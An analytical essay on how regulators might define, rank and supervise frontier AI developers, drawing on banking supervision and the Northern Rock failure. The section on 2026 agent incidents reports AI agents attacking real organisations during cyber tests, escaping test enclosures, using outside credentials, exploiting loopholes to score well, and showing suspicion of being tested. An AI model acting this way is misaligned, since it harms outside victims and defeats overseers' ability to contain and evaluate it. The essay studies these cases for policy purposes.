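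The cost of crossing the revenue threshold is probably modest too. If a large developer's duties cost $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million and 0.05% for one with $20 billion. Even at 2%, few firms would turn away a $50 million contract to avoid the duties. A more realistic danger is that officials base the detailed requirements on the existing practices of the companies that lobby them, and a newcomer with a different approach to safety then has to copy those practices.

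Other critics worry instead that exempting small developers leaves out some of the dangerous ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to a scenario in which models well behind the frontier can help many people make biological weapons. If only a few firms behind the frontier had such models, a second entity-based rule could cover them. If the models were everywhere, governments might consider restricting their possession, but this would seriously limit personal liberty and it is doubtful that it would work. Ball and Ramakrishnan put more hope in making infrastructure resilient to misuse, which frontier models would help with.

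A single threshold can't satisfy both groups of critics, because raising it to spare newcomers leaves out more small developers that may be dangerous. A legislature can reduce this conflict by applying the least expensive duties to the most developers. For example, it could require any developer above either a compute or a spending threshold to register and report serious incidents, and reserve audits and close supervision for the biggest spenders. The regulator could then add a small developer to the closely supervised group if there is evidence that its model has a dangerous capability. Because exceeding either threshold would be enough to require registration, Larkfield would still have to register despite its more efficient model. The US rules mostly cover only developers that exceed every threshold, which keeps the number of companies small but lets a developer leave by falling below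 just one.

The weak point of this arrangement is the power to add developers. A regulator with few staff might rarely use it, and a company it singled out would probably go to court. The regulator would also need a way to notice small developers, such as tips from researchers or its own tests of popular open-weight models. These problems seem easier to solve than finding one number that stays accurate as the technology changes.

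### Keeping thresholds up to date

The numbers in these laws will all become outdated, so it matters who can update them. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply to it.

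Those preferences favour compute and spending over capability, because a developer can't know in advance what tests will find. The department also can't change anything itself, so the legislature has to pass an amendment, which could take a year or more after the evidence has changed. But elected politicians remain responsible for who falls under the law, and a company can't remove itself by persuading one official.

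In the EU, the Commission can itself raise or lower the compute threshold through secondary legislation, which is faster, though the Parliament and the member states can object.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let an official in the Department of Commerce raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them, after a review at least every two years. New figures could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Allowing only increases protects small companies from a regulator that wants more power, and raising a threshold is the right response when cheap computing brings ordinary models under the law. But the official would be unable to respond properly if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute. The bill requires the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these will often be a reason to lower the compute threshold.

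## Can those developers be ranked against one another by risk?

Once a law has defined which developers it covers, officials must still decide which to examine most closely. Banking and environmental regulators often do this by scoring each firm. Some organisations outside government already publish scores for AI developers, although these mostly reflect what the companies promise and disclose.

### How other regulators score firms

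Banking regulators score likelihood and severity separately. In the United States, supervisors rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS). They also give the bank an overall rating, which is a judgement rather than an average of the six and mainly indicates how likely the bank is to get into trouble. Supervisors keep the ratings confidential because customers might rush to withdraw their money from a badly rated bank.

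A small bank with the worst rating can fail without much effect on other banks. The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, therefore scores the largest banks by how much damage their failure would do. Five categories count equally: size, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and activity across borders. A bank with 3% of the total size of the sampled banks gets 300 points for size. A bank that averages at least 130 points across the five categories counts as globally important and must hold extra capital. The Committee sorts these banks into a few bands with different capital requirements, rather than relying on their exact rank.

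Many other regulators combine inherent risk and control risk in a single score. Black and Baldwin report that the environmental regulator for England and Wales gives management quality relatively little weight, whereas Portugal's triples its weight to encourage firms to improve. Environmental regulators also tend to score firms on past violations, while financial supervisors try to judge what a firm will do next. Supervisors can be badly wrong even about a familiar kind of business, as they were about the bank Northern Rock before 2007.

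Suppose that an AI regulator scores inherent risk out of 10 and multiplies it by a factor for controls, where a lower factor means better safeguards. Developer A has very capable models and strong safeguards, and developer B has less capable models and weak safeguards:

A: 9 × 0.4 = 3.6

B: 5 × 0.8 = 4.0

The regulator would examine B first. But if A's safeguards are slightly weaker than it claims and its factor should be 0.5, A scores 4.5 and ranks first. They tie when A's factor is 4.0 ÷ 9, or about 0.44, so an error of 0.05 in that factor is enough to change which company the regulator examines first.

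An error of 0.1 in the factor changes A's score by 0.9 but B's by 0.5. The regulator therefore needs its best evidence about safeguards at the companies with the most dangerous models. Multiplying the scores also assumes that a 9 is 1.8 times as dangerous as a 5. If A's models could do ten times as much harm as B's, A's safeguards would have to be ten times as effective for the two companies to be equally risky.

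### Scores for published safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a company explains how it intends to identify and control catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the 2024 summit in Seoul. They adapted their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

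The researchers used 65 criteria in four groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs its own decisions. Each group counted for a quarter of the total, and the researchers weighted the criteria within each group by how important they thought each one was. A framework that didn't mention a practice scored 0% for it, one that covered it moderately well scored 50%, and an exemplary one would score 100%. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more then checked all 780 scores.

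The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would score only 54%. The researchers deliberately set a standard that the industry doesn't yet meet, so these figures are better for comparing companies than for judging how safe they are.

Companies received some of their lowest marks for risk tolerance. Meta scored highest, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. Most companies described in words an outcome they wanted to avoid. xAI gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

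OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires many more victims than xAI's, but no company stated what probability of such harm it would accept or documented how it had set its tolerance. A regulator therefore can't tell which company accepts more risk.

The order near the top also depends on the weights. Anthropic beat OpenAI by one point because it scored 49% for governance and OpenAI scored 35%. If governance had counted for 15% of the total instead of 25%, with the rest split equally among the other groups, OpenAI would have led by about 33% to 32%. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had contributed to G42's framework.

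Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works or the company follows it. A company could earn a good mark for defining capability thresholds even if it set them so high that no model would reach them. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. The scores can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, about two months after the researchers published their scores, Anthropic replaced the framework they had assessed.

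### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than written frameworks. The institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition in July. It compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas:

- risk assessment, such as tests for dangerous capabilities
- current harms, including privacy, safety benchmarks and military use
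- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning plans and research for controlling much more powerful systems
- governance, including protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing

Seven experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about. They could weight the indicators within an area as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the areas, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), and the French company Mistral came last with an F (0.33). The industry did worst in existential safety, where no company got better than a D+.

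Without fixed weights, experts can focus on what they consider critical, but the results are harder to check. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't tell which indicators separated OpenAI's 2.28 from Google DeepMind's 2.01. The evidence came mainly from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered, and the institute had to assume that official reports were true. Protecting model weights from theft is a large part of control risk, but the institute couldn't assess how well companies do this because they rarely disclose it.

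Ten of the indicators concern information sharing. They include whether the company completed the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company could improve its grade on both indicators without making any model safer.

### What the two rankings measure

Only five companies appear in both rankings.

| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
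|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.01) |
| xAI | 16% | F (0.65) |

The rankings are the same except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments about modelling threats and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. Broader assessments also give credit for safety research and documents about individual models.

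This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rankings aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence for the section on frameworks, although the institute's own experts did the grading.

Both rankings roughly estimate the factor for controls in the example of A and B, largely from what companies publish, but leave out the inherent risk that it multiplies. A regulator that started with the lowest scores would go first to Cohere or Mistral, whose models are less capable than those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

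Direct tests of models come closer to measuring risk. In December the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the best result on resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was processing. Google's place in a ranking would therefore depend on which model and which behaviour the regulator chose. A low rate of misbehaviour also doesn't show how much harm a model could do when it misbehaves.

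### The agent incidents of 2026

The index is based on evidence up to 3 June. In July, agents built on models from the index's two top-ranked companies attacked real organisations and people during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

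Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari attributes both OpenAI's incident and one involving Meta's Muse Spark model to weaknesses in test environments and access controls.

Some of the only comparative figures come from an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in late July, a few days before Anthropic's disclosure. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Of the 19 such actions the institute counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in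 UK cyber test* reports that seven models took part, and that testers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The count of 17 actions to 2 overstates the strength of the evidence. If each run used one model, GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one or two runs, so Mythos 5's 17 came from only eight or nine. An agent that has left its test once may well do so several times in the same run. The published counts also don't show how many of the 122 runs used each model, so they aren't enough to calculate a rate for either.

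Anthropic later made a more controlled comparison by restarting several models from the same point in a recorded test and watching what they did next. Mythos 5 began an attack on a real software project in 83% of these replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari. The starting point may have favoured the other models, since it presumably came from a run in which Mythos 5 had gone on to attack, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

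Other models have the problem too. In September, the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a full simulation with the model's cybersecurity filters off. The Next Web reported that Astra completed an attack outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These incidents do not necessarily discredit rankings with Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. A company can have better safeguards than its competitors and still be more dangerous if its models are capable enough. Companies that test their models for hacking skill also create more opportunities for this kind of accident. The incidents are better evidence that the leaders' safeguards were weaker than they had believed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from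 "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made the company less certain.

### Why incident counts mislead

The number of incidents that a company reports depends on four things:

reports = risky tests × incidents per test × share detected × share disclosed.

Suppose developer C runs 10,000 risky tests and has one incident per 1,000 tests. It detects eight of its ten incidents and discloses all eight. Developer D runs 5,000 risky tests and has one incident per 250 tests. It detects four of its 20 incidents and discloses two. Judged by disclosed incidents, C appears four times as dangerous as D, although D's agents are four times as likely to cause an incident in any one test.

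The break-in at Hugging Face shows that detection is a practical problem. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. A less alert victim might never have noticed, and a regulator that counted reported incidents would then have given OpenAI a better score.

It can also be hard to decide whose record an incident belongs on. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes the institute admitting that its own design choices partly enabled the agents' behaviour. Anthropic didn't run that test, so it would be unfair to count the incident against the company as if it were a failure in its own laboratory. If several developers hired the same contractor to run their tests, one mistake by the contractor could put an incident on each developer's record.

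These incidents happened during tests, some with safety filters deliberately off, so they are better evidence of how well testers contain their agents than of the risk to customers using the finished product. A company that never tests its models without filters will have fewer such accidents but will also know less about what its models can do.

With few companies and few serious events, chance can easily produce a ranking. Suppose two equally dangerous developers each average one serious incident a year. If incidents occur independently, the developers' counts will differ in about 69% of years, and in about 26% of years one will have at least two more than the other. Banking supervisors can check their ratings against a long record of banks that survived or failed. An AI regulator comparing five or ten developers would need many years of incidents to do the same, and the models would have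 changed several times by then.

Scoring companies on incident reports also gives them a reason not to report. Suppose that each report adds one point to a developer's risk score, that the regulator discovers one concealed incident in ten, and that discovery adds five points. A company that hides an incident can expect 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points, compared with one point if it reports. The penalty for concealment would have to exceed ten points for reporting to produce the lower expected score. A company could respond to such a penalty by searching less thoroughly for incidents, because the penalty wouldn't apply to those it hadn't noticed.

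US aviation deals with a similar problem by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An AI regulator could likewise leave a developer's risk score unchanged after a prompt and complete report, and raise it for a late report, an incident that an outsider discovered first, or a second accident with the same cause. A company could then have repeated serious accidents with different causes without its score rising, as long as it reported each one promptly and completely. To address this, the regulator could investigate any serious accident, whatever the developer's score.

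### New models, unequal access and gaming

A score can become wrong within weeks because developers replace their models so quickly. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened enclosure. A model could solve most of the more than 1,800 scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5, released in June, used files or credentials outside the enclosure in 39% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 in September and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 in November. By November, a regulator rating Anthropic on its July incidents would have been judging a model two versions old.

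The improvement may be smaller than it appears, because Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI's results in the AI Security Institute's simulation worsened from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, so officials can't assume that a newer model is safer.

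Comparisons also require evaluators to have similar access to each company's models. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (ITPro, relying on the Financial Times) reports that Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the AI Security Institute before the model's release on 1 September, although US organisations had access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports the same and says this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

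The report is probably accurate, since a British government spokesperson didn't dispute it when ITPro asked, and instead pointed to the institute's recent test of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had not replied to ITPro, so its reasons are unclear. UK officials reportedly saw the decision as part of a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies, and the US government had restricted foreign access to two earlier Anthropic models in June.

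METR, an outside group, did test the model, and Anthropic says METR's findings on its ability to speed up AI research were consistent with the company's own assessment. The AI Security Institute tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, before release. But in September a British official could have compared OpenAI's newest model only with an older one from Anthropic. By Anthropic's own figures, that older model escaped its enclosure nearly twice as often as the one the institute didn't receive.

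Companies will also try to improve their scores without reducing their risk. Some large banks have cut back certain activities at year-end, when the Basel Committee's indicators are measured, and expanded them afterwards. An AI developer could rewrite its framework to match a published checklist, or train its models on tasks that resemble a well-known benchmark. Stelling and colleagues recognise that public scores may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. A regulator can make gaming harder by keeping some tests secret and changing them often, but developers then have less chance to challenge a poor result.

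### What a coarse ranking could rest on

A regulator could still defend a ranking with two or three broad bands. Suppose it can estimate each developer's control factor only to within 0.1, and a third company, developer E, has an inherent risk of 2 and a control factor of 0.7.

| Developer | Inherent risk | Control factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 2.7 to 4.5 |
| B | 5 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
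| E | 2 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The ranges for A and B overlap, so the regulator has no good reason to rank one above the other. Both are clearly above E, even on the most favourable assumptions about their safeguards. The evidence therefore supports only two bands, with A and B in the higher one and E in the lower.

The regulator should judge a developer's inherent risk mainly by how its most capable models, including those it uses only internally, perform on common tests of dangerous abilities. It should also consider how many agents the developer runs, how much access they have to the internet and to important systems, and whether the developer publishes its models' weights. These facts are easier to establish than the quality of a safety culture, and most don't depend on the developer's promises.

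The regulator should give full credit only for safeguards that outsiders have tested. Suppose it keeps the control factor at 0.8 or higher until then. Developer A then scores 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 and ranks above B, but can get back to 3.6 by letting evaluators confirm that its safeguards are as good as it claims. This gives companies a reason to grant access without treating a refusal as misconduct. It could be hard on a company whose government prevents it from sharing a model, but the regulator would still know less about that company than about its competitors, and the consequence would be closer examination rather than a fine.

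How a company handles incidents is also useful evidence about its controls. Officials can ask how quickly it noticed that an agent had left its test environment, whether it told the victims, and whether the same fault happened again.

Black and Baldwin recommend scoring a firm's risk separately from its willingness to cooperate, because a firm can manage its risks well and still resist its regulator. If resistance raised the risk score, the regulator would concentrate on the firms hardest to influence, and if it lowered the score, firms would have a reason to resist.

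Outside access to developers may soon improve. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. It also describes three proposals in Congress that would create a federal regulator to evaluate advanced models. OpenAI has agreed to allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company, according to the commentator thezvi in *AI #197*. If each company chooses its own auditors, they may use different methods, so their reports won't necessarily be comparable. To compare developers, a regulator would have to require at least some identical tests, under the same conditions and with the same level of access.

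Officials would need to revise the bands after every major release or serious incident. Even then, the top band would probably include most of the companies at the frontier, since their models have similar capabilities and nobody has measured their safeguards precisely enough to separate them. An official could use the ranking to justify spending more time on OpenAI or Anthropic than on Cohere, but not to decide whether to examine OpenAI or Anthropic first.

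## How should a small regulator divide its attention?

A regulator that ranked developers accurately by risk still wouldn't know where its time would do the most good, because some companies' risks are much easier to reduce than others'. Black and Baldwin illustrate this with two invented firms. Millco presents 80 units of risk but has a single site and well-organised managers who take instruction. Scatterco presents 90 units and has many sites and disorganised managers who don't take instruction. Spending £5,000 on enforcement at either firm would cut Millco's risk to 20 units or Scatterco's to 70. A regulator that spent the money on the riskier firm would therefore remove 20 units of risk instead of 60.

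The better choice can change after the first visit, because it depends on how much the next visit to each firm would achieve. If spending a second £5,000 on Millco would remove only 10 of its remaining 20 units, the regulator should move on to Scatterco.

Focusing on the firm where risk would fall most can be unfair. Scatterco's neighbours face more danger than Millco's, but they would get less protection because Scatterco's managers are worse. Black and Baldwin don't say which firm should come first. They do recommend scoring a firm's willingness to cooperate separately, which lets officials see where they could reduce risk with little effort and decide openly how much weight to give that.

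A separate score also helps officials decide how to respond to a firm. Two firms might have the same high risk score because neither understands its duties, but only one is willing to learn. Training may be enough for that firm, while the other may need the threat of a fine.

The main difficulty is estimating the reductions in risk. Black and Baldwin think a regulator can do this when it knows a firm well and has dealt with many similar problems, as with some workplace injuries, but that it is extremely hard for rare and unusual events. An AI regulator could probably estimate how much a better-sealed test network would reduce break-ins by agents, because testers can run the same agents in both networks. It has no comparable way to estimate how much a year of meetings with a developer would reduce the chance of an epidemic.

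### Northern Rock

A regulator can also neglect a firm whose importance it has scored correctly. On the evening of 13 September 2007, the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, had received emergency support from the Bank of England. Long queues formed outside its branches the next day. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* describes this as the first run on a British bank since Victorian times.

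The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated Northern Rock, used a risk-based framework that considered how much damage a firm's failure would do and how likely the firm was to get into trouble. It classed Northern Rock as "high impact". Yet only three of the FSA's more than 2,000 staff worked on the bank permanently, according to Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock*, although other teams also visited. The last full review had been in February 2006, and the next was due three years later. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, told MPs that this interval was inadequate.

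The low level of attention is easier to understand given the other half of the score, the bank's chance of getting into difficulty. BBC News' *FSA to 'learn lessons' from Rock* (2007) reports that Sants told the same committee the FSA had rated this "a low probability". Northern Rock depended heavily on borrowing from financial markets rather than on savers' deposits. When those markets largely stopped lending in August 2007, it couldn't replace the money. Sants maintained that nobody could have foreseen the combination of events, but MPA's *FSA admits Northern Rock lessons* reports that he also said the FSA should have carried out extreme stress tests.

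The FSA's internal auditors later examined its supervision of Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007. They found that the FSA did not require supervisors to give any developed financial analysis to the panel that reviewed each firm's risk. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* reports that such analysis might have drawn attention to the bank's ambitious growth targets, narrow margins and reliance on markets. The panel did pick out a handful of issues for close supervision, including the finance director's approaching retirement. *FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008) reports that the FSA's supervisory team had proposed a full review every two years, but managers chose every three.

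Day-to-day supervision was even weaker than the score implied. Between January 2005 and 9 August 2007, supervisors held eight "close and continuous" meetings with Northern Rock, five of them on one day and two by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43, although it is unclear whether that figure covers the whole period or only 2007. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008), which reports these figures, adds that a department mainly responsible for insurance companies supervised Northern Rock until June 2006. Three heads of department were responsible for the bank during the period, and none met its senior managers.

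The FSA's scoring, staff allocation and view of the wider system all failed in some way. Its score for Northern Rock was accurate on impact but not on probability. The score alone can't explain the neglect, though, because the auditors found that the FSA supervised Northern Rock far less intensively than other high-impact firms. Supervisors also failed to record the bank's growing risks in the FSA's database. Doing so might have alerted senior staff. Nothing in the system required anyone to reconsider how much scrutiny the bank needed.

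Staff at the FSA broke some of its procedures, but the procedures themselves allowed a high-impact bank to go three years between reviews and did not require anyone to analyse its finances. The FSA's director of internal audit therefore seems too generous to the risk-based framework in concluding that it was sound and that the problem was mainly how staff had applied it (Mondo Visione, *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*).

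The framework's larger fault, common among supervisors before the crisis, was that it neglected the connections between banks. *The Turner Review*, a 2009 report by the FSA's chairman, Lord Turner, adds that new international capital rules had occupied many skilled staff, so liquidity, banks' ability to pay their debts when due, got too little attention. InsureReinsure reports Turner as saying that missing the big picture mattered far more to the crisis than any failure to supervise a particular firm. His judgement concerns the whole crisis, and he had an interest in reaching it because the agency he headed had supervised particular firms badly.

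In the Northern Rock case, the best-documented failure is the FSA's poor use of its staff. No one knows whether more staff would have saved the bank. The FSA's board thought that even acceptable supervision might not have changed the outcome. The Treasury Committee blamed the bank's directors first, for a "reckless" business model, but also found that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty.

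Afterwards, the FSA set a minimum number of supervisors for each high-impact firm and had specialists check the supervisors' work. It also decided to focus on high-impact firms "regardless of probability of failure". Varma (2008), in *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision*, objected that this made sense only if nobody could assess the probability reliably, since supervisors should normally consider both impact and probability.

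The objection is reasonable for banks, but for frontier AI it partly supports the FSA's policy. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a given developer will lose control of a model, so an AI regulator has good reason to keep a minimum team on each developer whose failure could be catastrophic. For more frequent harms, such as fraud with cloned voices, the regulator should use the evidence on probability.

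A regulator can also check its old scores against what happened. Black and Baldwin report that some regulators that did this found their supervisors routinely overestimated the quality of firms' controls by about 30%. One then changed its scoring weights to correct for the bias. An AI office could do the same each year, even if no catastrophe has occurred, by comparing its ratings of developers' test environments with the escapes and near misses that followed.

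### Dedicated continuous supervision

Dedicated continuous supervision, in which a permanent team follows a single firm, is the opposite of what happened at Northern Rock. The team has a legal right to the firm's information and can decide what to ask for. It receives information constantly, instead of waiting for a scheduled inspection or a product launch. Nuclear power and banking are the main industries that use this kind of supervision.

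Most supervision of large US banks is routine. The banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly figures, and supervisors meet regularly with managers at every level. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of asking managers how they became comfortable with a decision. Sometimes supervisors examine one subject in depth. They generally start with how the bank manages its risks, and check the underlying data if something looks wrong.

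Officials supervising an AI developer might receive weekly figures on how often its monitoring software had stopped an agent. They could read samples of models' written reasoning and ask the safety staff which results had worried them. If a new model did surprisingly well on a safety test, officials could repeat the test themselves. They might not need an office in the building. US nuclear inspectors have offices at the plants because so much depends on physical equipment, whereas bank supervisors can do almost everything remotely. But officials who need to examine a model's weights should do so on site, because taking a copy away would give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

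Supporters argue that a company can prepare more easily for a standard report than for questions it can't predict. They add that AI changes quickly, so a review timed to a product launch could miss harm, such as the break-ins of July 2026, from a model still in testing or internal use. The expense is easier to justify when only a few companies need such close attention.

In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15–20 staff working exclusively on each of the eight largest and most important bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. At that rate, six frontier developers would need

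6 × 15 = 90 to 6 × 20 = 120 people.

The two units that handle enforcement and model testing at the EU's AI Office have about 72 staff. If all of them worked only on those six developers, each developer would get 12. If only a third could be spared from writing guidance, handling other companies and coordinating with national authorities, each developer would get four, one more than Northern Rock had.

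The American figure may be more than an AI regulator needs, because the largest banks employ many more people than frontier developers and operate a much wider range of businesses. But bank supervisors have established measures of risk and decades of experience, while AI supervisors would have to spend part of their time working out what to measure.

There is also little evidence that larger teams of supervisors prevent failures. *The Turner Review* compared supervision in four countries after the financial crisis. In the United States, a single agency had more than 30 people on site at a bank the size of Citibank, in addition to staff from two other agencies. A major British bank would have 10–20 supervisors even after the FSA's reforms, with none permanently on site. Yet the American system had been no more successful at preventing bank failures. Canada used few supervisors per bank and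 Spain used many, but both had so far come through the banking crisis better than Britain or the United States.

A comparison of four countries can't settle the question, because they also differed in mortgage rules, capital requirements and much else. Turner also had a reason to play down the value of a larger staff, since his agency had fewer supervisors per bank than its American counterparts. But the comparison counts against the assumption that having 120 supervisors would be much safer than having 60. A team of any size will miss the danger if it asks the wrong questions, and before 2007 most supervisors were not asking about liquidity.

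### Capture, evasion and cost

Officials who spend years with one company may start to serve its interests. They might hope for a well-paid job there, or come to share the outlook of colleagues they like and admire. This is called regulatory capture. Close supervision makes it more likely than standard reporting does, because supervisors have more discretion and much of their work is confidential. An official who decides not to pursue a worrying test result may never have to explain why in public.

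Peter Wills, who has argued for supervising frontier developers in this way, lists several remedies from banking. Regulators can move supervisors to a different firm at least every five years, make them wait several years before working for a company they supervised, and have outsiders review their work. They can examine one subject at every firm at once to see if a colleague has been unusually lenient. Some of these remedies would cause problems for a small AI office. Few people know both how frontier models work and how one developer tests them, so when the office moves such a person, it loses knowledge it can't easily replace. A long wait before joining a developer might also discourage good candidates from applying.

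Examining one subject across all developers seems the most useful approach for an AI regulator. Three officials could spend two months comparing how every frontier developer isolates its agents during tests. They would learn which company was out of line with the rest, and they might also discover that several companies relied on the same faulty software, which a team assigned to a single developer wouldn't see.

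Firms can also deceive their supervisors. Supervisors depend on firms to collect and summarise information, because no team could read it all, and two managers who want to keep a secret can talk in person. The usual reply is that a company caught hiding something can expect deeper and more costly investigations. Evasion is also easier under most other forms of regulation, which give officials less information. This is a good reason to prefer supervision to periodic reports, but supervisors' information will still be incomplete.

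The threat of punishment can make firms less willing to share information. Australia's prudential regulator supervises its riskiest institutions intensively without using formal enforcement, while the country's securities regulator relies more on deterrence. As an anecdote, Black and Baldwin repeat an Australian lawyer's joke that firms give the prudential regulator what it asks for but call their lawyers when the securities regulator asks. The EU's AI Office faces the same problem because it can both question developers and have them fined. It could let its safety unit hold regular technical discussions with developers and pass only serious breaches to its compliance unit. Developers would still know that anything they said could reach the compliance unit, so the separation would help only if the Office published clear rules about when that would happen.

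The cost of employing 120 supervisors is a smaller obstacle than it looks. If each cost €150,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be €18 million, or €3 million for each of six developers. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company with sales of €500 million. Financial regulators commonly charge such costs to the firms they supervise, and the FSA paid for its expansion after Northern Rock partly by raising its fees. An AI regulator funded this way wouldn't have to compete with other public spending. It might become reluctant to upset the companies that pay for it, but a fee fixed by law reduces that danger because no company can negotiate or withhold it. Funding doesn't guarantee experienced staff, though, and the AI Office has already had trouble recruiting.

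### Making a small staff go further

Outside auditors can do some of a regulator's work. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of large frontier developers. In California, an early version of SB 813 would have let the state authorise private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have made AI auditors enrol with the state.

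The possible saving is large. Suppose that a full review of one developer takes officials 2,000 hours, and that reading an auditor's report takes 200. Reviewing six developers directly would take 12,000 hours. If officials read six reports and repeated one audit in full as a check, they would spend

6 × 200 + 2,000 = 3,200 hours,

which leaves 8,800 hours for other work, or about five full-time staff.

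The saving is worthwhile only if the audits are sound. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may be lenient in order to be hired again, and a lenient certificate would be even more valuable if it brought protection from lawsuits. Black and Baldwin recount that before the financial crisis, British regulators assumed that credit rating agencies, the banks and the markets would keep complex securities from threatening the financial system. It would be better for the regulator to choose the auditor and bill the developer. Private examiners can work on a regulator's behalf, as in Switzerland, where the financial regulator uses contracted accountants extensively to examine banks. The regulator still needs enough expertise to recognise a bad report.

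A regulator can use incident reports to decide when to change its plans. Northern Rock's supervisors had no triggers that required them to reassess the bank, even as its funding became riskier. An AI office could reopen its assessment of a developer within two weeks whenever an agent left its test environment, a model's weights were stolen, or a new model did much better than its predecessor on a test of dangerous abilities. The last trigger is important because it doesn't require anything to have gone wrong. But if the triggers are too sensitive, the office will spend its time on minor events at the companies that report most conscientiously.

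Random checks protect against errors in the scores themselves. A regulator that visits only highly ranked developers never finds out which of the others it has underrated. Suppose there are 20 low-ranked developers, of which four are much more dangerous than their scores suggest. If officials examine four of the 20 at random each year, the chance that they will find at least one of the dangerous ones is

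1 − (16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17) ≈ 62%.

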